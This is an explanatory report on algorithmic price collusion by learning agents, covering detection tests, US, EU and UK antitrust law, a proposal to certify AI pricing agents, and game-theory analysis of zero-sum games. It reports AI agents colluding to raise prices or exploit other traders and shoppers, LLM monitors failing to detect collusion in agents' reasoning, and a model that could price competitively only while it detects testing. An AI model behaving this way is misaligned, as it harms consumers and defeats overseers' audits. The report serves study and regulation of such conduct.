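Courthoud's proposed test relies on such missed opportunities. It freezes one agent's strategy and retrains the other with exploration reset to its initial level. The retrained agent earned more, whether the agents saw only their own prices or also each other's. When the frozen agent always charged the competitive price, retraining found no more profitable strategy.

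However, the test is better at finding collusion that an agent could exploit than collusion that forms an equilibrium. Perfect retraining would give the same results as the best-response calculation, so in the two-price market, two sellers that use the one-round punishment would pass, while two that always price high because of a learning error would fail. In the original experiment of Calvano and colleagues, about half of the pairs did form an equilibrium along the path they followed.

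An authority could hardly order every firm in a market to stop learning while one retrained its program. Courthoud therefore also tried retraining an agent on its own past data. For each combination of the previous prices and the agent's new price, he took the most recent profit and the prices that followed, then calculated the best strategy from these records. Agents that had been colluding switched to more competitive prices. But when the agents could see each other's prices, profits did not rise significantly, which he attributes to overfitting. Including older data would reduce the noise but might describe a strategy the rival no longer uses.

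### Three tests in an electricity market

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou combined several tests in their simulated electricity market. Four generators supply a network with seven connection points. Each generator's bid is a rising price schedule, and its agent chooses how steeply the schedule rises. The operator then meets demand as cheaply as the bids and the power lines allow.

The agents used TD3, a method in which one neural network chooses an action and others estimate its value. They trained for 100,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.99. Each agent set its bids using only its own history, but during training the networks that estimated values could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not share. The result is therefore stronger evidence about agents that train jointly and then bid independently than about agents that also learn independently.

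The experiment covered 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in costs, and power lines with or without binding limits. Binding limits raised prices substantially, because a generator can charge more when cheaper power cannot reach its customers. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then selected three settings for testing. In each, bids were fairly stable and below the maximum, and at least one generator could have gained by changing only its own bid.

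They applied three criteria:

1. If one generator starts to bid for immediate profit, do the others lower their bids until it loses money, and then return to their old bids?
2. Does the behaviour become more competitive if the agents have a very short memory and give little weight to the future?
3. If the generators take turns making their most profitable one-round change, do the first ones gain initially and later end up worse off?

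When demand was low, two settings met the first and third criteria. In one, all three rivals responded to the deviation. In the other, two rivals punished it while the third barely changed its bid, probably because the punishment worked without the third rival's help.

The second criterion gave a mixed result. Short-sighted agents no longer punished deviations, but their bids did not consistently fall. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support for tacit collusion, because punishment depended on memory and patience. But they had expected prices and profits to fall, and they attribute part of the mark-up to limits on the power lines. High bids persisted without punishment, so retaliation was probably not their main cause.

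The third setting, with medium demand, met none of the criteria, and the researchers attribute its high prices to market power. A learning error may also have contributed, because the generator they forced to deviate kept its extra profit and so had apparently missed an opportunity to earn more.

### What each test can detect

The table shows the result each test would ideally give for different causes of high prices. "Market power" here means that each seller charges the price that earns it the most in a single round.

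| Test | Learned retaliation | Learning error | One-sided commitment | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-regret audit | Both sellers fail | Both sellers fail | Only the committed seller fails | Sellers pass |
| Forced price cut | Rival punishes | No punishment if learning is frozen | Rival adapts, which can look like punishment | Rival may adapt but does not punish |
| Retraining one agent | No gain if the strategies form an equilibrium | Gain | Depends on whether the frozen rival still reacts | No gain |
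| Short memory and little patience | Prices should fall | Prices can stay high | Prices can stay high | Prices stay high |
| Taking turns to make the best one-round change | Early gain, later loss | Early gain, later loss | Early gain, later loss | No gain |

The audit and the last test detect high prices from any of the first three causes but cannot distinguish between them. A forced price cut helps identify retaliation, provided the researcher tests every seller. The audit may be enough for an authority that wants to protect buyers, but one that must prove coordination needs more evidence.

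### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two firms that independently keep their prices high have not necessarily entered into any of these. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful."

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained in 1988 that courts tolerate such pricing because they cannot easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. The swap-regret audit would require almost exactly that of a pricing program, because the audit counts only the current round's profit. This requirement is more practical for software than for managers, since programs with low swap regret already exist.

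Courts can infer a conspiracy from parallel prices together with "plus factors", meaning evidence that makes independent action less likely, so plaintiffs do not need a written agreement or a recording of a meeting. Hartline and colleagues recount that the Supreme Court found illegal collusion without proof of explicit communication in cases from 1939 and 1946, but that later decisions have required more proof. If two separate programs learn to retaliate against each other, their prices might be the only evidence.

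The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, including some that involve no agreement. The commission has used it against an Amazon pricing program that allegedly raised prices when it predicted that other shops would follow. Amazon allegedly designed the program to do this, so the complaint does not resolve how the law treats a program that learns such behaviour unaided.

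European Union law uses a broader term, "concerted practice", which Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers alongside agreements and decisions by associations of firms. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without having reached an agreement. But the Court of Justice has held that firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' existing and expected conduct. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* case, it ruled that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

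In *Eturas*, a 2016 case, the administrator of a shared booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in collusion unless they distanced themselves from it. Two programs that only observe each other's public prices exchange no such message. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors state that a firm is liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm chose the price. Someone must still show that the pricing was illegal.

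### RealPage and the laws on shared algorithms

The US Justice Department sued RealPage, the rental software company, in August 2024. Attorney General Merrick Garland alleged that its algorithm "enables landlords to share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents," as Hartline and colleagues quote him. The case rested on shared data and a common supplier, so it did not require the court to decide whether separate programs can learn to collude.

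In November 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company would stop using competing landlords' non-public data to recommend current rents, and could train its models on such data only if they were at least 12 months old. It would also remove features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms restrict the software's data and design, but do not require RealPage to show that rents are competitive.

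In a 2017 submission to the OECD, the US authorities wrote that firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if this makes interdependent pricing more likely. In 2024, the department argued in private lawsuits that competitors can break the law by jointly relying on an algorithm even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations. A federal appeals court took a narrower view of one such case in August 2025, holding that hotels in Las Vegas did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

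Two states have passed laws aimed at shared algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method in a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. The bill also makes it easier to sue under the state's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. They still have to show that a conspiracy is plausible and eventually prove it.

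New York's law of October 2025 applies only to rental housing. It covers software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms, and the landlords who follow those recommendations. RealPage sued to block it the following month. A separate New York law requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but does not address coordination between sellers.

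Neither state law clearly covers the two bookshops if each trains its own program on public prices. If both used the same language model, California's definition might apply, but their both using it would not be enough to violate the ban on conspiracy.

British law, like EU law, covers agreements and concerted practices. In 2016, the CMA fined one of two online poster sellers that had used software to carry out their agreement. The other paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. Here too, the offence was the agreement, not the use of software.

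### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof to firms, which would have to show through tests that a reasoning model competes before letting it make market decisions. It argues that authorities cannot rely on finding intent in either the firm's instructions or the model's written reasoning.

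The paper supports this with a test of a small DeepSeek model in the standard two-seller market, over 20 runs of 300 rounds. When told to maximise profit, the agents charged 1.67 on average and reached a profit index of 0.44. An instruction to avoid collusion raised the average price to 1.90 and lowered the index to 0.19, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so not all reasoning models fail this way.

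In another experiment, the researchers steered the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, using the difference in activity between rounds that had led to more collusion and rounds that had led to less. Steering towards competition lowered the index to 0.01, and steering towards collusion raised it to 0.78. Another language model that read the agents' reasoning rated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and seven models acting as judges also failed to track the change. This is strong evidence against certifying this model by its written reasoning, although it does not show that collusion is equally hard to detect from the reasoning of unaltered models.

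A certificate would instead depend on prices and profits. The paper proposes four principles:

- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
- The agent must charge close to the competitive price. A low profit index is not enough, since overcharging can also produce one.
- The agent faces copies of itself as well as known collusive and competitive opponents.
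- The certificate applies to a fixed prompt template, and further training or additional instructions void it.

A certificate could cover a model's use for one product in one region, or its use across many markets. Broad certificates would be cheaper for firms, but narrow ones would be easier to justify because prompts and opponents affect prices so much.

Critics might object that simulated markets are too simple. The paper gives two replies: this objection would rule out all controlled experiments, and real markets have features that help sellers coordinate, such as stable competitors and predictable demand. The second is weak because the standard simulated market already has a fixed set of competitors and constant demand. Calvano and colleagues found that varying either reduced collusion.

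Others might ask why software should face stricter rules than managers, who may lawfully match a competitor's price. According to the paper, the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is difficult and unstable among people, and AI agents remove that difficulty. Werner's experiment only partly supports this, because experienced people also kept prices well above the competitive level.

The paper also considers whether courts could simply adapt existing law. It argues that because high prices can have innocent causes, courts would need a way to attribute them to coordination, and that neither the agents' prompts nor their written reasoning reliably provides one. This is the paper's strongest argument for testing behaviour, but it supports auditing deployed programs as much as certifying them in advance.

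Finally, technical safeguards or competition between AI suppliers might solve the problem without regulation, although the paper points out that its agents colluded despite randomness in their choices and that firms have little reason to reject software that raises their profits. The steering experiment suggests that effective safeguards are possible, but firms would need a reason to use them.

A certified agent might still behave differently after the test. A model that detects it is being tested could price competitively until it receives its certificate. The paper suggests measuring whether the model's internal activity indicates that it has detected a test, and steering it to behave as it would in a real market. Authorities would need access to the model's internals to do this, but not to audit its prices and sales.

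## Why the zero-sum and nonzero-sum labels settle little for deployed systems

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Collusion is impossible in a zero-sum game with exactly two players, but possible with three or more. Most deployed systems affect more than two parties, so regulators usually can't rule out collusion without testing, even if they know the game is zero-sum.

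### What a two-player zero-sum game rules out

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains exactly what the other loses, so no outcome is better than another for both players. In matching pennies, for example, players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the choices match and loses 1 to B if they differ.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many actions has a value $v$:

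$$\max_x \min_y u_A(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u_A(x,y) = v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the players' strategies, which may be random. The left side is the highest payoff A can guarantee itself, and the next expression is the lowest payoff B can hold A to. By the minimax theorem, both equal $v$, so A receives $v$ in every Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies the value is 0, and each player secures it by choosing at random.

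Repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change its value $v$, the payoff A can guarantee itself, because either player can use its guaranteed strategy in every round. The folk theorem doesn't support collusion here, since no outcome gives both players more than their minimax payoffs. Committing to a strategy doesn't help A either, because A gets at most $v$ if B responds as well as it can. If both players use no-regret algorithms, A's average payoff also approaches $v$, so they cannot both gain as the two sellers with a shared list of random prices did. A learning error can still lower one player's payoff, but it raises the other's by the same amount.

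### Two against one

Suppose players A, B and C each pick 0 or 1. If one player picks differently from the other two, that player pays each of them 1. If all three choices match, nobody pays. The payoffs add up to zero in every round, and if all three choose independently at random, each breaks even on average.

But suppose A and B follow the same pattern and C cannot predict it. In half the rounds C happens to match them, and nobody gains or loses. In the other half C is the odd one out and loses 2. On average, A and B therefore each gain 0.5 per round and C loses 1.

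A has no reason to leave the pattern. In rounds when C matches B, leaving would make A the odd one out, and it would lose 2. In the other rounds, A earns 1 whether it leaves or stays. Leaving would therefore change A's average payoff from a gain of 0.5 to a loss of 0.5. Unlike in tacit collusion as economists usually define it, A and B can keep exploiting C without threatening each other.

A and B also don't need to exchange messages, since they might be copies of one program that use the same random seed. If C remembers only what the other two picked last round, they can keep C from predicting their next pick by repeating the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, because after either number a repeat is as likely as a change (own example). If A and B always picked 0, C would soon learn to pick 0 too.

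Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their analysis of larger games on such coalitions in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their simplest example, each of three players names a partner, and two players who name each other take half a unit each from the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the coalition and the outsider as the two sides of a zero-sum game, to which the minimax theorem applies. In the odd-one-out game, this approach gives any two players a joint gain of 1 but does not determine which two will team up.

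They also showed that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a fictitious player who makes no choices and receives minus the total of everyone else's payoffs. Adding such a player to the two-price market leaves the sellers' incentives unchanged, so they can collude as before. The zero-sum label by itself therefore doesn't rule out collusion when there are more than two players.

### Splitting a game into shared and opposed interests

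Most two-player games mix common and conflicting interests. Adam and Ehud Kalai proposed splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part. In the shared part, both players get the average of their two payoffs. In the opposed part, each player gets half of its own payoff minus half of the other's. The table shows this split for the two-price market (own arithmetic).

| | Both high | A high, B low | A low, B high | Both low |
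|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 0.337 | 0.118 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| Shared part | 0.337 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| Opposed part for A | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

If A undercuts B when both prices are high, A loses 0.095 through the shared part and gains 0.125 through the opposed part, for a net gain of 0.030. Both sellers would price high if only the shared part counted, and low if only the opposed part did. In that case, neither could profit from an arrangement with the other.

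A finer split separates what a player can influence from what it cannot. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, divide any finite game into three components:

- The nonstrategic component is the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the other players' choices.
- The potential component gives players the same incentives as if they all shared one payoff function.
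- The harmonic component contains cycles in which some player always wants to change its action, as in matching pennies.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use four components. To apply their split to the two-price market, let $s_A$ be 1 if A prices low and −1 if it prices high, and define $s_B$ in the same way for B. A's profit is then

$$\pi_A = 0.262 - 0.091\,s_B + 0.034\,s_A + 0.019\,s_A s_B$$

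| Component | Terms in A's profit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstrategic | $0.262 - 0.091\,s_B$ | B's low price hurts A |
| Equivalent to both a zero-sum and a common-interest game | $0.034\,s_A$ | A's low price helps A |
| Common-interest | $0.019\,s_A s_B$ | Both gain by charging the same price |
| Zero-sum | 0 | None |

The effects of A's own low price and of matching B, both of which A can influence, make up Candogan and colleagues' potential component, and the harmonic component is zero (own derivation). In a single round, the two sellers behave like partners whose common goal is low prices. Their interest in high prices lies entirely in the nonstrategic component, the part of each seller's payoff that its own choice can't change. Candogan and colleagues point out that this component doesn't affect a game's equilibria but does affect how good they are for the players.

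### What "equivalent to a zero-sum game" means

Two games are strategically equivalent if any player who switches actions gains or loses the same amount in both games, whatever the other players do. The games can then differ only in their nonstrategic components, the parts of each player's payoff that don't depend on that player's own action. Hwang and Rey-Bellet call a game zero-sum equivalent if it is strategically equivalent to some zero-sum game. Two-player games like this almost always have a single Nash equilibrium, which helps an analyst who needs a competitive benchmark.

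Zero-sum equivalence does not rule out collusion when the game repeats. Suppose that a low price always gains a seller 0.05 and costs its rival 0.20. Adding 0.15 to each seller's profit whenever its rival prices low does not change either seller's incentives. It also makes the game zero-sum, apart from a constant, because a seller that prices low now gains exactly what its rival loses.

In the zero-sum version, the sellers gain nothing by pricing high together. In the original, each earns 0.15 more when both price high than when both price low. Permanent retaliation then sustains the high price at any discount factor of at least 0.25 (own derivation). The two versions have identical incentives in a single round, but B's low price hurts A much more in the original. Retaliation works through this harm, which is part of the nonstrategic component of the payoffs that strategic equivalence does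 not depend on.

A game can be equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show this for three or more firms that choose how much to produce and face linear demand, a standard setting for studying collusion. When firms 1 and 2 both produce more, each reduces the other's profit by the same amount. Adding twice that amount to firm 3's payoff makes the total zero without changing firm 3's incentives, because firm 3 doesn't control what the other two produce.

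The odd-one-out game is another example. It is zero-sum, but it gives each player the same incentives as a game in which everyone receives 2 if all three match and nothing otherwise (own derivation). C has an incentive to match A and B, but it loses to them because it cannot predict their choice.

### Trading agents that profit at other traders' expense

Securities trading resembles a larger odd-one-out game. Every purchase is someone else's sale, so all participants' trading profits add up to zero. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* and found that learning agents can still profit together.

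In each period, two Q-learners know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period and decide how much of it to trade. They trade with noise traders, who buy or sell at random, and with other investors, such as people who follow price charts, who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above. A market maker also trades with them and sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the Q-learners and the noise traders. If the Q-learners trade aggressively on good news, they drive the price up and leave less profit for each other, so a cartel would have them trade cautiously.

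When there was little noise and many investors followed the simple rule, the agents reached a profit index of about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than they would have without collusion. They mostly traded cautiously, but after an unusually large price movement both traded aggressively for a period or two. This is a version of Green and Porter's price wars, in which each player responds to the market price because it can't see its rival's action. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the agents' memory, the index fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the high profits depended on this response.

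When there was a lot of noise, the agents could not learn much about each other from the price. They still earned more than the competitive profit, but when the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively, the other did not react. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning error that they call over-pruning:

1. An aggressive order that meets unlucky noise makes a large loss, and the agent sharply lowers its estimate for that action.
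2. The agent then avoids the action, so it rarely collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.
3. If the noise is lucky instead, the agent repeats the action and soon learns that its estimate was too high.

Cautious actions survive more often because they involve smaller losses. The memoryless sellers' stale estimates kept prices high in a similar way, but here random losses cause the error. More noise weakened the first mechanism and strengthened the second, so profits were highest when noise was either very low or very high.

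The table shows who paid for these profits in the simulations with many rule-following investors.

| Noise | Each AI trader | Rule-following investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| High | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high | 54.5 | 16 | About −125 |

The market maker roughly broke even in all three cases. Most of the AI traders' profit comes from knowing the asset's value in advance and would exist without collusion. If collusion raised profits by 10%, it accounts for about 5 of the 54 that each agent earned in the low-noise case, and about 10 of the 108 that other investors lost (own arithmetic). Collusion also made prices less informative, which harms people who rely on accurate prices but don't trade, so the market is no longer zero-sum once they are counted.

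Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper says the agents had none. Goldstein, interviewed separately by Rogelberg (2025) for *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, argues that communication is the wrong thing to look for in algorithms. Brown's objection is stronger against over-pruning, which Dou and colleagues concede may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. But the other investors lose the same amount whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

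A more practical objection is that the agents needed 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle. At a thousand periods per second, this would take about six hours to 19 months (own arithmetic). Dou and colleagues answer that trading firms already train such programs in simulated markets. But when Calvano and colleagues paired their Q-learners with new partners, the Q-learners lost most of their collusive profit, so it is unclear how much of the first mechanism would survive the move to a real market.

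In later work on agents that plan ahead, collusion takes the opposite form. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* adds investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Informed traders can profit by trading aggressively together, which pushes the price away from the asset's value and draws these investors in. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes this as coordination to manipulate such investors.

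This kind of coordination is difficult because each trader has a reason to abandon the plan once a large bubble has formed, and because the others can do little to punish a trader who deviated if no bubble forms. In simulations, agents with planning modules still learned to coordinate without communicating. A regulator who looked only for unusually cautious trading would miss these agents.

### A platform, its sellers and a shopping agent

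Agents can also harm a third party without rewarding or punishing each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online platform, six sellers and an AI agent that shops for consumers. The platform decides how much a product's rank depends on its quality and how much on the seller's payment. Sellers choose how much to pay for a better rank and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the shopping agent. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning, while the shopping agent follows a fixed formula with biases based on studies of language models.

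The next table gives consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 trials.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the platform | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, learning by both sides would reduce surplus by 17.4%, but the actual loss is more than twice that. When the platform ranks products by quality, better sellers can invest more in their descriptions, which steers the shopping agent towards good products. When payments determine the ranking, sellers of poor products can buy the top positions and then write descriptions that turn those positions into sales.

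The sellers' profits fall because they spend more competing for position. Affonso calls the result vertical tacit collusion, but it lacks the higher profits for all participants and the retaliation that define tacit collusion between rivals. It is closer to an ordinary contest between sellers, run by a platform that benefits from it, and consumers bear much of the cost.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the shopping agent's formula. First place in the ranking adds 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price together change the score by only about 0.15. When Affonso gave the agent no biases, the extra harm from joint learning almost disappeared. The simulation is therefore good evidence that separate optimisers can jointly exploit a strongly biased agent, but weaker evidence about how much consumers lose with real shopping agents.

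### Players, rewards and time

The label depends first on which participants the analyst counts. The two trading agents on their own play a nonzero-sum game, because both can gain by trading cautiously. Counting everyone they trade with makes the game zero-sum without changing how the agents behave. In the two-price market, the game is still nonzero-sum after counting the buyers, because high prices cost buyers more than they earn sellers.

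The label also depends on the reward the agents pursue, so knowing the market is not enough to classify the game. Suppose each owner in the standard test market rewards its program for the difference between its own profit and its rival's. Few owners would choose this reward, but it makes the game between the programs zero-sum without changing the customers or costs. If the sellers can charge any price, both then charge 1.25 in every equilibrium, however often they meet. This is well below the competitive price of 1.473 and gives each a profit of 0.122 instead of 0.223 (own derivation).

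With language models, the reward is harder to establish. A firm can tell an agent to maximise profit, but the model's training did not necessarily reward profit, and the agent may follow a different rule. Lee's GPT sellers, for instance, were told to maximise profit but mostly stayed close to one another's prices. An analyst who works out the payoffs from the prompt may therefore misjudge what the agents are optimising.

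A repeated game can be nonzero-sum even when every round is zero-sum, if the players discount future payoffs differently. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.5 and B's is 0.95. If A takes 1 from B today and gives back 1 in each of the next two rounds, A's discounted gain is 0.25 and B's is about 0.85, so both are better off.

Without a binding contract, though, A would default on its first repayment. No equilibrium lets both players gain in this way. At any point, each player can secure the value of the rest of the game, so a player that still owed more than it expected to receive would abandon the arrangement (own derivation). A difference in patience therefore changes the label but doesn't make collusion possible.

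### Worst-case and equilibrium analysis

An analyst who cannot rely on the label can still use worst-case or equilibrium analysis. Worst-case analysis calculates what one party can guarantee itself if all the others act against it. Equilibrium analysis looks for the Nash equilibria that arise if each party pursues its own reward. PRISM-games supports both. They give the same payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, but can differ widely in other games, as the table shows (own derivation).

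| Payoff per round | Worst case | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A in matching pennies | 0 | 0 |
| C in the odd-one-out game, everyone chooses independently | 0 | 0 |
| C in the odd-one-out game, A and B share a hidden pattern | −1 | −1 if they use it to match |
| A in the two-price market, single round | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| A in the two-price market, repeated with patient sellers | 0.223 | 0.223 to about 0.35 |
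| Buyers in the two-price market, repeated with patient sellers | 0.327 | 0.327 to 0.715 |

Worst-case analysis requires no information about the other parties' rewards, and it covers harm from any cause, including retaliation, learning errors and shared software. But it treats self-interested parties as if they wanted to do damage. If sellers could charge any price and cared only about hurting buyers, they would charge so much that nobody bought anything, but their actual interest in profit prevents this. For the same reason, worst-case analysis cannot distinguish a market where collusion is easy from one where it is impossible. A seller that relied on it in the two-price market would always price low and never find out whether its rival was willing to keep prices high.

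In the odd-one-out game, C can guarantee itself 0 if A and B choose independently, but only −1 if they can share a pattern that C does not see. Even a worst-case calculation therefore depends on whether the other players' choices can be correlated. An analyst who treats two copies of the same model as independent opponents may underestimate the harm they can do.

Equilibrium analysis accounts for incentives, so it can show that a lower discount factor or slower detection makes high prices unsustainable. But the analyst must know the rewards, and the analysis may give a wide range of answers, as the last two rows of the table show. It also misses outcomes that are not equilibria. The over-pruning traders could each have earned more by trading aggressively, and about half of the simulated pairs in den Boer and colleagues' two-price experiment ended at strategies that were not in equilibrium.

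An authority that wants to protect buyers can combine the two methods. In the two-price market, the worst case for buyers is a surplus of 0.327, the same as under full collusion. If the authority can accept that outcome, it doesn't need to know how the sellers' programs learn. Otherwise, it has to examine the programs' rewards, memory and shared components to find out how likely that outcome is.
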